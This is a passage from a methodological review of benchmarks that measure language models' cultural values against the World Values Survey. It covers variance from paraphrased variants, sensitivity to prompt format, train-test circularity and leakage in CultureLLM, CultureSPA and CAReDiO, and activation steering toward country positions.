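| Dilemmas | Question | Label in the audit | What the survey asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting a degree the parents chose, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
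| Working after marriage | 75 | Gender | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | 45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority |
| Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative | 31 | Obedience | Men as business executives |
| Seeing a therapist, missing a religious event for work | 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

Eight of the ten dilemmas are paired with the wrong survey question. For instance, the World Values Survey (2023) lists the divorce question as number 185. The figures suggest that the data also come from the wrong questions, although it is possible that only the question numbers are wrong. On the supposed divorce question, Germany (2.35) and India (2.39) come out almost equal, although Germans are generally much more accepting of divorce. On the supposed authority question, China has the lowest possible figure and Mexico the highest, which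 fits a question about confidence in the government much better.

The study had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the five questions, and its matches agreed with the study's on seven of the ten. This tests whether a dilemma about marriage belongs with a question labelled "divorce", but not whether the label is right.

The rescaling has a separate problem. According to the paper, a figure of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average lies at the end of the survey's scale, which would require every respondent to choose the same extreme option. The German figure for confidence in universities doesn't fit the published formula either. The World Values Survey (2023) counts give an average of about 1.97 out of 4, which the formula converts to 2.30, but the audit's table has 2.09. The study probably used the lowest and highest country averages as the ends of the scale instead. A 5 would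 then mean "more individualist than any other country", while the judges' 5 means "strongly individualist", so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

The figures at the ends of the scale also help produce the two most striking results. Japan has a 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and 5 is the highest rating a reply can get, so advice to Japanese users can never count as too individualist on those four. Nigeria has a 1.00 or 1.09 on four dilemmas, so almost any advice to Nigerians on them will count as too individualist. Jeripity Venkata checked that Japan's result holds without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but the dilemmas matched to religion, which account for two of the 5.00s, were still included.

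One third of the Nigerian replies are also unsuitable for measuring how the models treat Nigerians. The study used English as Nigeria's language, so the prompt that uses the local language but names no country is identical to the American baseline. Nothing in that prompt indicates that the user is Nigerian, but the study still compared the models' advice with Nigerian opinion.

The duplicate also helps check whether naming the user's country in the judges' prompt changed how they rated identical advice. The average ratings were 4.23 for the American baseline and 4.17 for the Nigerian duplicate, so the country's name seems to have had little effect, at least in this case.

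The ratings are therefore probably useful even without the survey figures. When the English prompt included "I am from Nigeria", the average rating fell from 4.17 to 3.78. It was 3.05 for users who said they were from India and 4.40 for those from Germany. The models adapted their advice, whereas Pourdavood found that Claude hardly did. This may be partly because the models differed, since the audit's estimate for Claude alone was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The situations also differed. Most of the audit's dilemmas set the user's wishes against those of a family or community, and in these a country's name may suggest how serious the consequences of refusing would be.

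## What additional variants contribute to a measurement

A generator can turn 50 survey questions into 1,000 variants within minutes, but the result is not necessarily equivalent to a test with 1,000 separate questions. Extra variants can average out the effects of wording, show how large those effects are, and cover content that the seed questions leave out. One kind of variant can't do all of this, because variants must ask the same thing to average out wording but something different to cover new content.

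### The variance of an average score

Suppose a researcher takes n seed questions, has a generator write m variants of each, and scores a model's answer to every variant from 0 (as far as possible from the answer key) to 1 (a match). The score on variant j of seed i is then:

score = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average score the model would get on all the questions the researcher might have chosen, aᵢ is how much better or worse than μ the model does on seed i, and eᵢⱼ is how far its score on variant j is from the average for that seed. B² is the variance of a between seeds, W² is the variance of e within a seed, and a and e are assumed to be independent.

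All m variants of a seed share the same aᵢ, so averaging over them leaves it untouched. It does divide the variance of e by m, which gives the average for one seed a variance of B² + W²/m. Averaging over n seeds divides all of this by n:

variance of the average score = B²/n + W²/(nm)

More variants shrink only the second term. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the test's average and μ. The table shows what happens with 50 seeds if B is 0.20 and W is 0.15, two values chosen purely for illustration:

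| Design | Variants in total | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seeds, 1 variant each | 50 | 0.035 | 50 |
| 50 seeds, 5 variants each | 250 | 0.030 | 70 |
| 50 seeds, 20 variants each | 1,000 | 0.029 | 76 |
| 50 seeds, unlimited variants | No limit | 0.028 | 78 |
| 100 seeds, 1 variant each | 100 | 0.025 | 100 |

Doubling the number of seeds reduces the standard error more than adding any number of variants. A researcher who treats the 1,000 variants as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.008, less than a third of the correct figure. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reported 95% margin of error would be about 1.5 points instead of 5.6.

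Survey statisticians express the same result as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between seeds. In the example, ρ is 0.04 ÷ 0.0625, or 0.64, so the design effect for 20 variants is 13.2 and the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 13.2, or about 76. In large families, even a weak resemblance between variants greatly reduces the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, where the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

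The problem also appears in tests of other abilities, but its size varies a lot. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, however, the median ρ was 0.034. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a test that presents the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

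Paraphrased survey questions are probably closer to the mathematics templates than to the programming tasks. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison of Egypt and the United States, just over three-quarters of the versions of a question got the same answer. Researchers who have scored at least two variants per seed can estimate B and W from their results instead of guessing.

Asking the same variant repeatedly adds even less. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) put 224 scenarios to 20 models, at least 30 times each. They used a sampling temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's replies, so the models nearly always repeated themselves. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, but the median model's responses carried only about as much information as 227 independent ones.

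### When paraphrases help more

The formula treats the seeds as a random sample from a larger set of possible questions. If a researcher cares only about agreement on these particular 50, the between-seed term disappears and the standard error falls from 0.021 with one variant each to 0.005 with twenty. Precision then depends almost entirely on the number of paraphrases, but the conclusion no longer extends to the culture's other values.

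This choice matters for the 300 test dilemmas that Dang, Kieu and Masud based on the ten map questions. With the example's B and W, the dilemmas would be worth about 15 independent questions as a test of cultural values in general. They might be much better as a test of the map, because those ten questions define it.

In a middle case, the target is the whole World Values Survey. If a researcher draws 50 of its 259 value questions at random, the between-seed term is multiplied by 1 − 50/259, or 0.81, and it falls to zero if the test uses all 259. Qiu found that such corrections can matter a great deal. Without them, the formula predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured figure was 3.5. None of this helps with hand-picked seeds, like CultureLLM's, because they can differ from the rest of the survey in ways that no standard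 error reflects.

Paraphrases are also more useful for comparing two similar models, such as one model before and after training. Both versions will tend to do well on the same seeds, and this shared variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question for this reason. Suppose the two models' seed effects correlate at 0.9, while their wording effects are unrelated. With the same B and W, the standard error of the difference is then 0.033 with one variant per seed and 0.014 with twenty, which could make a gain of three points distinguishable from chance.

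### Errors that all the variants share

The calculation so far assumes that each variant has its own wording error. In practice, the variants in a test usually share the same opening instruction and generator, and often list the options in the same order. If any of these choices pushes the model's answers in one direction, adding variants won't average the effect out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds a term for this. In simplified form, it is S²/k, where k is the number of different instructions or formats and S² is the variance between them.

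If S is 0.05 in the example and the researcher uses a single format, the standard error with 1,000 variants rises from 0.029 to 0.058. The choice of format then contributes more error than the seeds and the wording together. Using four formats would reduce the standard error to 0.038.

Shared wording effects are sometimes tiny. In Messing's analysis of a general knowledge test, four versions of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average. But wording probably matters less for questions with a correct answer than for questions about values, because a model that has learned the correct answer will tend to give it however the question is presented.

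### How far answers move with format and wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how question format affects the answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Without changing the content of the questions, they listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Reversing the order of the options could therefore change a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

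In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had five models role-play a man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, and reversed the scales of the ten map questions. GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh, which included partial credit for near misses, fell from 85.0 to 61.9 out of 100, moving it from the best of the five models to the worst.

Kabir and colleagues report that reversing the order improved this score in most cases. With English prompts, it rose in ten of the 15 combinations of model and country and fell in five. But the average change was about −0.5 points, and the average size of a change, regardless of direction, was 8.2 points, which looks more like noise than improvement. Some of this variation may be random, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and, with ten questions, a few changed answers can shift the score substantially. The Bengali results can't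 show whether reversing the order helps, because for all five models, the printed Bengali scores for the last three of the study's four formats are identical to the English scores for the first three. Somebody seems to have pasted the English scores into the wrong columns.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared several kinds of change in four families of open models. Their opinion questions came from the World Values Survey and two other questionnaires, and their factual questions from three knowledge tests. Consistency is the share of versions of a question that received the model's most common answer:

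| What changed | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Some words, replaced with near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 |
| Instruction, in a logically equivalent form | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Spelling, with small mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Instruction, paraphrased | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Labels of the options | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Layout of the prompt | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Order of the options | 0.328 | 0.485 |

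Models were less consistent on opinions than on facts under every kind of change, and superficial changes to the presentation mattered more than changes in wording. The paraphrases reworded the instruction rather than the survey question, so the 0.888 figure may not hold for variants like CultureLLM's.

The figures for option order look too low. A model that knows the answer will usually choose it wherever it appears in the list, so a consistency of 0.485 would mean the models seldom knew the answers. The researchers may have compared the letters the models chose without converting them back to answers. If so, a model that always chose the same answer would appear inconsistent whenever that answer moved. The paper describes such a conversion for changed labels, but not for reordered opinion options.

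*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) gives a more believable estimate because it does keep track of the content. Swapping the positions of the options changed between 16.6% and 31.2% of the choices. Among the models tested, Qwen3-32B was at the high end of that range, and Ministral 3-14B changed about 21 to 22% of its choices.

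Newer commercial models aren't necessarily consistent either. Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, how justifiable homosexuality is, using 30 versions of the opening instruction. Its answer changed from the first version in 25 of the other 29. The changes were mostly modest, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. The same question looked reliable for the twelve models as a group, partly because four of them always answered 10. An estimate of wording effects for one model therefore can't be applied to another, and the leading models of December 2026 may behave differently again.

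Some preferences do survive rewording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes work in which Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the preferences stayed coherent under translation, rephrasing and new option labels. They also concluded that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. But when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to similar comparisons, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. More paraphrases without a neutral option would only have confirmed the original ranking.

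Researchers who expand a survey should vary how the questions are presented as well as how they are worded. The way that takes the fewest queries is to ask the model each variant twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, and average the two answers. This cancels a constant preference for the first or last option. Asking twenty paraphrases in one fixed order takes ten times as many queries as asking one question in both orders, and it leaves that preference in place.

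### Counting new content

The variance formula can't show whether variants cover more of a culture, because it takes the range of possible questions as given. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, tried to measure coverage directly. CAReDiO is a method in which a language model repeatedly revises questions and answers to make them central to one culture and distinct from others. To compare the resulting dataset, CARDSet, with earlier ones, they had GPT-4.1 extract the distinct cultural points from each. The table covers the datasets with 1,000 samples per culture:

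| Dataset | Main content | Cultural points | Average sample length | Points per 1,000 units of length | Cosine similarity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | Paraphrases | 245 | 48.6 | 5 | 0.246 | 0.616 |
| CulturePark | Opinions from dialogues | 495 | 68.6 | 7 | 0.235 | 0.406 |
| CultureSPA | New questions | 518 | 46.7 | 11 | 0.261 | 0.410 |
| CultureData | Merged hand-made datasets | 1,521 | 16.8 | 91 | 0.199 | 0.330 |
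| CARDSet | Revised questions and answers | 2,027 | 200.4 | 10 | 0.251 | 0.324 |

As expected, paraphrases contain the fewest points, and new questions contain about twice as many. But CARDSet's samples are more than four times as long as CultureSPA's, which gives them room for more points. Dividing by length (fifth column) makes the two about equal and leaves the hand-made data far ahead. This correction is rough and probably penalizes long samples too much, since later sentences tend to repeat earlier points. Even so, the raw count gives CARDSet an advantage that has little to do with its method.

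The count depends on how finely GPT-4.1 divides the material. CultureLLM has only 50 seed questions, so one might expect about 50 points rather than 245. A single question can touch on several aspects of a culture, but GPT-4.1 may also have counted different wordings of one opinion as separate points, or extracted points from rewrites that had changed the original question's meaning. Running the same extraction on the 50 seeds alone would be useful.

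CultureLLM looks about as varied as CARDSet when measured by cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of samples. But it looks by far the most repetitive when measured by Self-BLEU, which is based on how much of each sample's wording recurs elsewhere in the dataset. The cosine average can hide repetition because few pairs of samples share a seed. If 1,000 samples consist of 20 variants of each of 50 seeds, only 19 of the other 999 samples share a given sample's seed. Even if those 19 were exact copies, they would raise the average similarity by less than 0.02. Self-BLEU is better at detecting paraphrases because one or two samples with similar wording are enough to raise a sample's score.

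Yao and colleagues write that CARDSet has lower similarity within each culture than earlier datasets, but by their own cosine figures, only CultureSPA has higher similarity than CARDSet. The claim doesn't hold for Self-BLEU either, because CultureBank, an earlier dataset drawn from TikTok and Reddit, scored 0.167 in the same comparison, about half of CARDSet's 0.324.

None of these figures shows that the points are true. Yao and colleagues had people from the relevant cultures rate samples for accuracy and importance, and CARDSet scored higher on both. Those ratings are better evidence of quality than any count, although a set of accurate statements can still leave out large parts of a culture. More points also don't guarantee better answers to survey questions, since models trained with CultureLLM's data answered them about as well as models trained with CARDSet.

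### What to expect from each kind of variant

Paraphrases add no new content, but a handful per seed is enough both to average out wording effects and to measure them. With five variants of each of 50 seeds, a researcher can estimate W with a standard error of about 5%. However, the estimate combines the model's sensitivity to wording with any changes of meaning introduced by the generator, so a model that reacts sensibly to "vanity" in place of "pride" will look unstable.

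The best number of paraphrases depends on what another seed would cost. If adding a seed costs c times as much as adding a variant, the most efficient choice is:

m = (W ÷ B) × √c

With the values from the example and a seed that costs 100 times as much as a variant, m is 7.5. If seeds and variants cost the same, m is below 1, so the researcher should write one variant per seed and spend the rest of the budget on more seeds. Wave 7 has 259 value questions with human answers that are free to download, so until those run out, each new seed costs only the extra model calls. Writing 20 paraphrases of each of 50 questions makes little sense while more than 200 real questions go unused, unless the model saw the survey in training and the researcher wants to avoid its wording.

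New questions can widen coverage and reduce the between-seed error, because questions on the same topic resemble each other less than paraphrases do. Suppose the total variance stays at 0.0625 but ρ falls from 0.64 to 0.16. Then 1,000 new questions from 50 seeds are equivalent to about 248 independent ones instead of 76. This gain assumes that the answer key is right. If the generator's picture of Kenya is wrong in the same way throughout, a longer test will measure agreement with that picture more precisely. New questions are also a poor test of wording effects, because a difference in content may explain why two of them get different answers.

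Scenarios extend a test to situations in which people might really ask a model for help, and they can show how much the model's apparent values depend on the situation. Didenko and colleagues designed their test to measure this dependence. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a scenario for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of the map's two dimensions, such as equality or scepticism. The test has no answer key, and a model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or self-expression side. The average score across the 20 models was 0.80 when they judged somebody else's behaviour and 0.57 when they acted on a user's behalf. It was 0.76 for family scenarios and 0.55 for scientific ones.

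An average over scenarios therefore depends on the mix of scenarios, and a test with many family dilemmas will make every model look more liberal. The models' rankings varied less across roles, at least at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions, but T-lite, a small Russian model, moved from 19th to 4th on one dimension. The study also kept the options in a fixed order. Among the 141 scenarios where a simple word check could identify the secular or self-expression option, that option came second in 129. A model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal in all four roles, which could make the rankings seem more stable than they are.

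Scenarios reduce the error in a survey-based score only if they measure the same construct as the survey question, and most of the dilemmas that the Vietnamese participants answered didn't clearly do so. If a scenario meant to measure happiness measures attitudes to duty instead, writing 20 more like it improves the estimate of attitudes to duty, not of happiness. When models reply with free-text advice, the choice of judge also affects the score. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, differences between the language models that rated the replies accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the judges' instructions had little effect by itself. The two judges in Jeripity Venkata's audit agreed only moderately, so a third judge might have improved its estimates more than another ten dilemmas would have.

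## When one survey supplies both the questions and the answers

Most of the tests described so far take their questions and answer key from the same survey, but this doesn't by itself make them circular. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), for example, put wave 7 questions to language models and compared the replies with those of human respondents, as Tao and colleagues had done. This is much like taking the survey to a new country, where people hear the same questions without seeing the earlier answers, so their own answers may or may not match. The same is true of a model, unless it has memorised published survey results.

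Circularity begins when researchers also use the survey to build the model, the prompt or the variants. It takes four forms:

| Form | What the researchers reuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on questions from training | Questions and recorded answers | Testing CultureLLM on the whole survey |
| Scoring variants by inherited answers | Recorded answers, attached to new wordings | A test made of paraphrases |
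| Testing on the seeds behind the training data | Topics and style of the questions | CultureSPA's test on its own 260 seeds |
| Using the key as a prompt or tuning target | The target country's recorded answers | Steering a model toward India's place on the map |

### A program that only looks things up

A program could store the recorded answers of CultureLLM's nine cultures to its 50 seed questions as 450 numbers. Given a question and the name of a culture, it would turn the question into a vector, find the seed question with the most similar vector and return that culture's stored answer.

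This program scores 100 for every culture on the seeds. It also scores 100 on paraphrases with inherited answers, as long as each paraphrase is closer to its own seed than to any other. CultureLLM's similarity filter makes this more likely by discarding rewrites that differ too much from their seeds. The program might confuse a few questions, since eight of the seeds share a long opening about the effects of immigration and differ only in their last words. A better similarity measure would probably fix that.

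The program contains only its 450 numbers, so it has to return one of them even if a user asks whether to let a stranger watch a suitcase. CultureLLM's seeds include no question about trusting other people. The closest one might be about robberies in the neighbourhood, and the program would then return a number for how often Jordanians and Iraqis report them.

A language model may understand far more than a program with the same perfect score, but the score can't show it. Researchers could run such a program as a baseline at almost no cost. If it does well on a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model understands a culture.

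### Testing on questions from training

Testing a model on the same survey questions it was trained on is the simplest way to reward memory. The effect can be large compared with the gains researchers report. Suppose a model scores 65 on the 260 questions that Xu and colleagues use as a test, then memorises the correct answers to 50 of them. If those 50 accounted for a proportionate share of the squared error, the distance between the model's answers and the correct ones is multiplied by √(210 ÷ 260), or 0.90, and the score rises to 68.5. The model answers the other 210 questions exactly as before, but its 3.5-point gain is more than three times what CultureSPA's training added with the basic prompt.

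Rewording the training questions doesn't remove the problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that match a test question in content but not in wording. They split several tests of reasoning and programming in half, trained a model on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, reworded questions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, as much as exact copies did. On MBPP, a programming test, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the half used for training, while reworded questions raised it by only 2.

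Reworded questions are also hard to find. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and then applied the filters that AI companies and researchers use to remove test questions. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the reworded matches. Searching a model's training data for the exact text of survey questions would therefore probably miss most paraphrases.

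### Scoring variants by inherited answers

A test can be circular even for a model that never saw the survey if it rewords the survey's questions but scores the model against people's answers to the original wording. This is because the test penalises the model for reacting to the change in wording, whether or not people would react the same way.

Suppose a test used Silber and colleagues' question with the word "freedom" but kept the answers people gave to the original wording. The lookup program would match those answers exactly, but a new sample of Germans could differ from them by up to 8 points. The test would then rate the program as more representative of Germans than the new sample.

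Training can make this worse. A model trained on CultureLLM's variants would gain points for treating vanity as pride, while a model without that training would lose points if it distinguished the two. The comparison would then favour the trained model partly because its training and its test share the same mistake.

Inherited answers are least suitable for scenarios, since the Vietnamese participants' choices in the dilemmas often had no clear link to their survey answers.

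### Testing on the seeds behind the training data

CultureSPA's training data contain no recorded answers and, apart from a few near-paraphrases, none of the test questions. A lookup program built from these data would return Llama 3's guesses about each country, so it would have no special advantage. But the 12,847 training questions imitate the survey's topics, phrasing and answer scales. Xu and colleagues tested the model on the same survey questions that served as examples for the training questions, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with this kind of question.

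Spiesberger and colleagues found such an effect. On MuSR, the gain of about 20 points was just as large on the half of the test that the model had never seen in any form. On MBPP, training on reworded questions raised scores by 7 points on unseen questions and by 2 points on the questions that had been reworded. Scores on related tests mostly stayed the same. Training on texts that were only similar to the MuSR questions barely changed accuracy, so a shared topic wasn't enough to produce the gain.

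These results come from tests with correct answers, and the training data included worked solutions by a stronger model, so we can't tell from them how large the effect is for survey questions. One of the related tests was also so hard that the model scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there.

For CultureSPA, two of Xu and colleagues' checks suggest that the effect is small. One used only 13 seed questions, so 247 of the test questions were not used to generate the training data, yet the score hardly changed. In the other, training on unchanged answers did not produce the same gains. Neither check removes the shared topics, because the generator still received the survey's topic names.

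CultureLLM's test of open-ended answers is harder to defend. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 survey questions on the seven seed topics and had it write 65 open-ended ones. CultureLLM and GPT-3.5 answered them, and Google's Gemini Pro chose the answer that fitted each culture better. The result is a win rate:

win rate = (CultureLLM's wins − GPT-3.5's wins) ÷ 65

CultureLLM came out ahead in eight of the nine cultures. Its largest lead, 0.615, was for Korean culture, although Li and colleagues report no obvious improvement on their Korean tasks outside the survey. A model trained to give firm opinions on seven topics has an advantage when the test questions cover the same seven. Gemini Pro judged the answers, with no Korean judges, so the test measures agreement with how Gemini Pro represents Korean culture.

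### Putting the answers in the prompt

Researchers can also give a model survey answers in the prompt, without any training. Xu and colleagues did this in a mild form, with prompts that included five real answers but not the answer to the question being asked. Even so, adding these answers to the basic prompt helped the untrained model slightly more than CultureSPA's training did.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, the study with forced-choice dilemmas, goes further by including the country's answers to all ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map in its detailed country prompts. For each question, Dang, Kieu and Masud used the answer option closest to the country's average. The Danish prompt, for instance, describes Soren, who thinks most people can be trusted, might sign a petition and finds God somewhat important. The study then measures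 how close the model comes to Denmark's position on the map, which summarises the same ten answers.

At least one of the ten answers looks wrong. The prompts describe the Danish, Indian and Vietnamese characters as "not very happy" and the Mexican one as "not at all happy", yet Danes regularly rank among the happiest people in the world. The survey codes "very happy" as 1 and "not at all happy" as 4, so the researchers probably read the scale backwards.

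### Tuning a model toward the key

The same study also steers models by changing their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. For each training dilemma, the researchers recorded the activations for the high option and for the low one. The average difference between them is a vector v, which points from traditional toward secular choices, for example. While the model answers, a program adds this vector to the activations h in four layers of the network:

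h′ = h + αv

The vector contains nothing about any country. The strength α does, because the researchers chose it separately for each model and country. They tried values from 0 to 0.6 and kept the one that brought the model closest to the country's position on the map. They then used the distance to that same position to judge the result:

| Model and country | Default | Country named | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and steering |
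|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, India | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, India | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama, India | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama, Mexico | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Gemma, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.63 |

Steering brought the models much closer in most cases, but the procedure makes this likely. The permitted strengths included 0, which means no steering, so the chosen strength can't do worse than the detailed prompt alone on the dilemmas used for tuning.

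Dang, Kieu and Masud calculated a preliminary vector from 180 dilemmas, chose the steering strength α with another 120, recalculated the vector from all 300, and tested the result on 300 others. The separate test can reveal when a strength works only on the 120 tuning dilemmas. When they steered Gemma toward Denmark, for example, a strength of 0.06 worked best on the tuning dilemmas, but on the test dilemmas the steered model was further from Denmark than the model with the prompt alone.

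The tuning and test sets contain separate dilemmas, but both come from the same ten survey questions and the same generator, and the researchers compare both with the same two coordinates. A good result therefore shows that the adjustment carries over to new dilemmas of the same kind, but not whether a model steered toward India would also give typical Indian answers about migration or corruption.

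Landing close to a country on the map can't even show that the model matches that country's answers to the ten questions. A position on the map is a weighted sum of answers, so errors can cancel out. A model that overstates both acceptance of abortion and national pride could land close to India without matching Indians on either question.

Researchers can tune a model toward the survey's answers with prompts as well as with steering vectors. Trying twenty role-play prompts and reporting the one that best matches the survey has much the same effect, even if that prompt contains no survey answers.

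### Looking for leakage in a comparison of methods

If survey-based training mainly teaches a model the test, it should raise survey scores but do little for results on other tests. Yao and colleagues, who developed CAReDiO, write that CultureLLM, CulturePark and CultureSPA do well only on survey questions and do worse than a simple role-play prompt on other tests, which suggests leakage and overfitting.

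They trained several models with each method's data. One of their tests uses the 260 World Values Survey questions and the alignment score from Xu and colleagues. CulturalBench-Hard, the test of cultural details, gives credit only when a model judges all four options of a question correctly. The columns show results for Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Gemma-3-27B:

| Method | Survey, Qwen | CulturalBench-Hard, Qwen | Survey, Gemma | CulturalBench-Hard, Gemma |
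|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.68 | 38.90 | 64.77 | 46.59 |
| Role-play prompt | 64.96 | 36.73 | 67.22 | 48.28 |
| CultureLLM | 65.49 | 34.79 | 66.99 | 46.31 |
| CulturePark | 57.83 | 34.41 | 65.95 | 46.34 |
| CultureSPA | 62.00 | 36.25 | 67.76 | 48.00 |
| CultureBank | 62.47 | 27.34 | 67.11 | 41.88 |
| CAReDiO | 65.26 | 40.20 | 67.96 | 48.88 |

CultureLLM's results on Qwen support the argument only weakly. It has the highest survey score in the column and falls 4 points below the untrained model on CulturalBench-Hard. But it beats the role-play prompt by only 0.53 points on the survey, when memorising its 50 seeds could have added about 3.5. Even that lead depends on China, for which CultureLLM scored 7.3 points higher than role-play. Across the other seven countries, it scored 0.4 points lower on average. On the survey as a whole, it scored slightly below role-play with Gemma and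 1.4 points below it with Llama 3.1-8B.

The other two methods fit poorly. CulturePark trains on recorded answers to survey questions, so leakage could easily have raised its score, but on Qwen it scored below the untrained model on the survey. Perhaps training on opinions written in prose made the model worse at picking a numbered option. CultureSPA, which has no recorded answers to leak, scored 3 points below the role-play prompt on Qwen and half a point above it on Gemma.

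A low score on CulturalBench-Hard isn't a reliable sign of leakage either. CultureBank, which comes from TikTok and Reddit, did far worse on it than any of the three survey-based methods, and CultureInstruct, a dataset built from web pages, scored only 18.19 with Gemma. Many kinds of fine-tuning seem to hurt performance on this test. The test is also rather small, with about 500 questions judging by the scores for individual countries, so each average has a standard error of a little over two points.

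The clearest hint of leakage may be in a different test, for which Yao and colleagues removed the World Values Survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and kept the ones from Pew. CulturePark's seeds also include Pew questions, and with Gemma it scored 59.74, the highest of all the methods, compared with 54.84 for role-play. But CultureLLM, which used no Pew questions, reached 58.15, so most of CulturePark's lead over role-play could come from practice with survey questions in general.

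CAReDiO depends partly on the survey. It uses none of the survey's questions or answers, but its starting topics include the survey's own, and one of its four question formats imitates survey items. Yao and colleagues also suggest generating more survey-style data to catch up with CultureLLM on survey tests. That might raise the score simply by making the test more familiar to the model.

CAReDiO argues that its gains are larger outside the survey than on it, which would rule out leakage as the explanation. But which gain is larger depends on the baseline. On Qwen, CAReDiO beats role-play by 3.5 points on CulturalBench-Hard and 0.3 on the survey, but it beats the untrained model by only 1.3 points on CulturalBench-Hard and 5.6 on the survey.

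The researchers were also comparing their own method with others, and one of their choices may have hurt CultureLLM. They used 1,000 training samples per culture for most datasets, but CultureLLM's results had declined at 1,000 variants in Li and colleagues' tests. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate, and two of the researchers, Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, had worked on CultureLLM. An independent comparison would still be more convincing.

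### CultureLLM's defence

Li and colleagues write that CultureLLM's improvement "does not come from the seed data" and refer readers to an appendix on how the survey relates to each task.

The appendix contains no measurements, only explanations of why the survey might be relevant to each task. Societies differ in how much offensive language they tolerate, for example, and attitudes to privacy could affect what people want from a spam filter. If these explanations are right, they support the opposite conclusion, because they describe ways the seed data could have caused the improvement. Perhaps the researchers meant only that the test questions don't overlap with the seeds. That is true, but it follows from the choice of tests, so the appendix isn't needed to show it.

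The choice of tests is a much better defence. Li and colleagues evaluated CultureLLM mainly on 59 existing datasets with 68,607 texts, most of which require a model to decide whether a post is offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The lookup program would be useless for these tasks, because it has no stored answer for whether a Turkish e-mail is spam. Memorised survey answers therefore can't directly explain why CultureLLM beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4.

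CultureLLM's improvement over GPT-3.5 may not come from a better understanding of culture. Every training example requires the model to choose one option. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives or replied that it couldn't judge a post without context, while CultureLLM usually gave a clear verdict. A model that has learned to give clear verdicts will do better on such tasks regardless of what it has learned about a particular culture. Some of the tests are also only loosely related to the culture they are meant to represent. One of the "Korean" datasets consists of English posts from Reddit. With Llama 2 as the base model instead of GPT-3.5, the average F1 score rose only from 0.391 to 0.409.

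A simple check is to train a model on one culture's survey answers and test it on another's texts. If Korean answers help with Arabic posts as much as Arabic answers do, the improvement isn't specific to Arabic culture. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with CultureLLM's training data and its 59 datasets. They trained a version of each model for each of ten cultures and tested every version on all ten.

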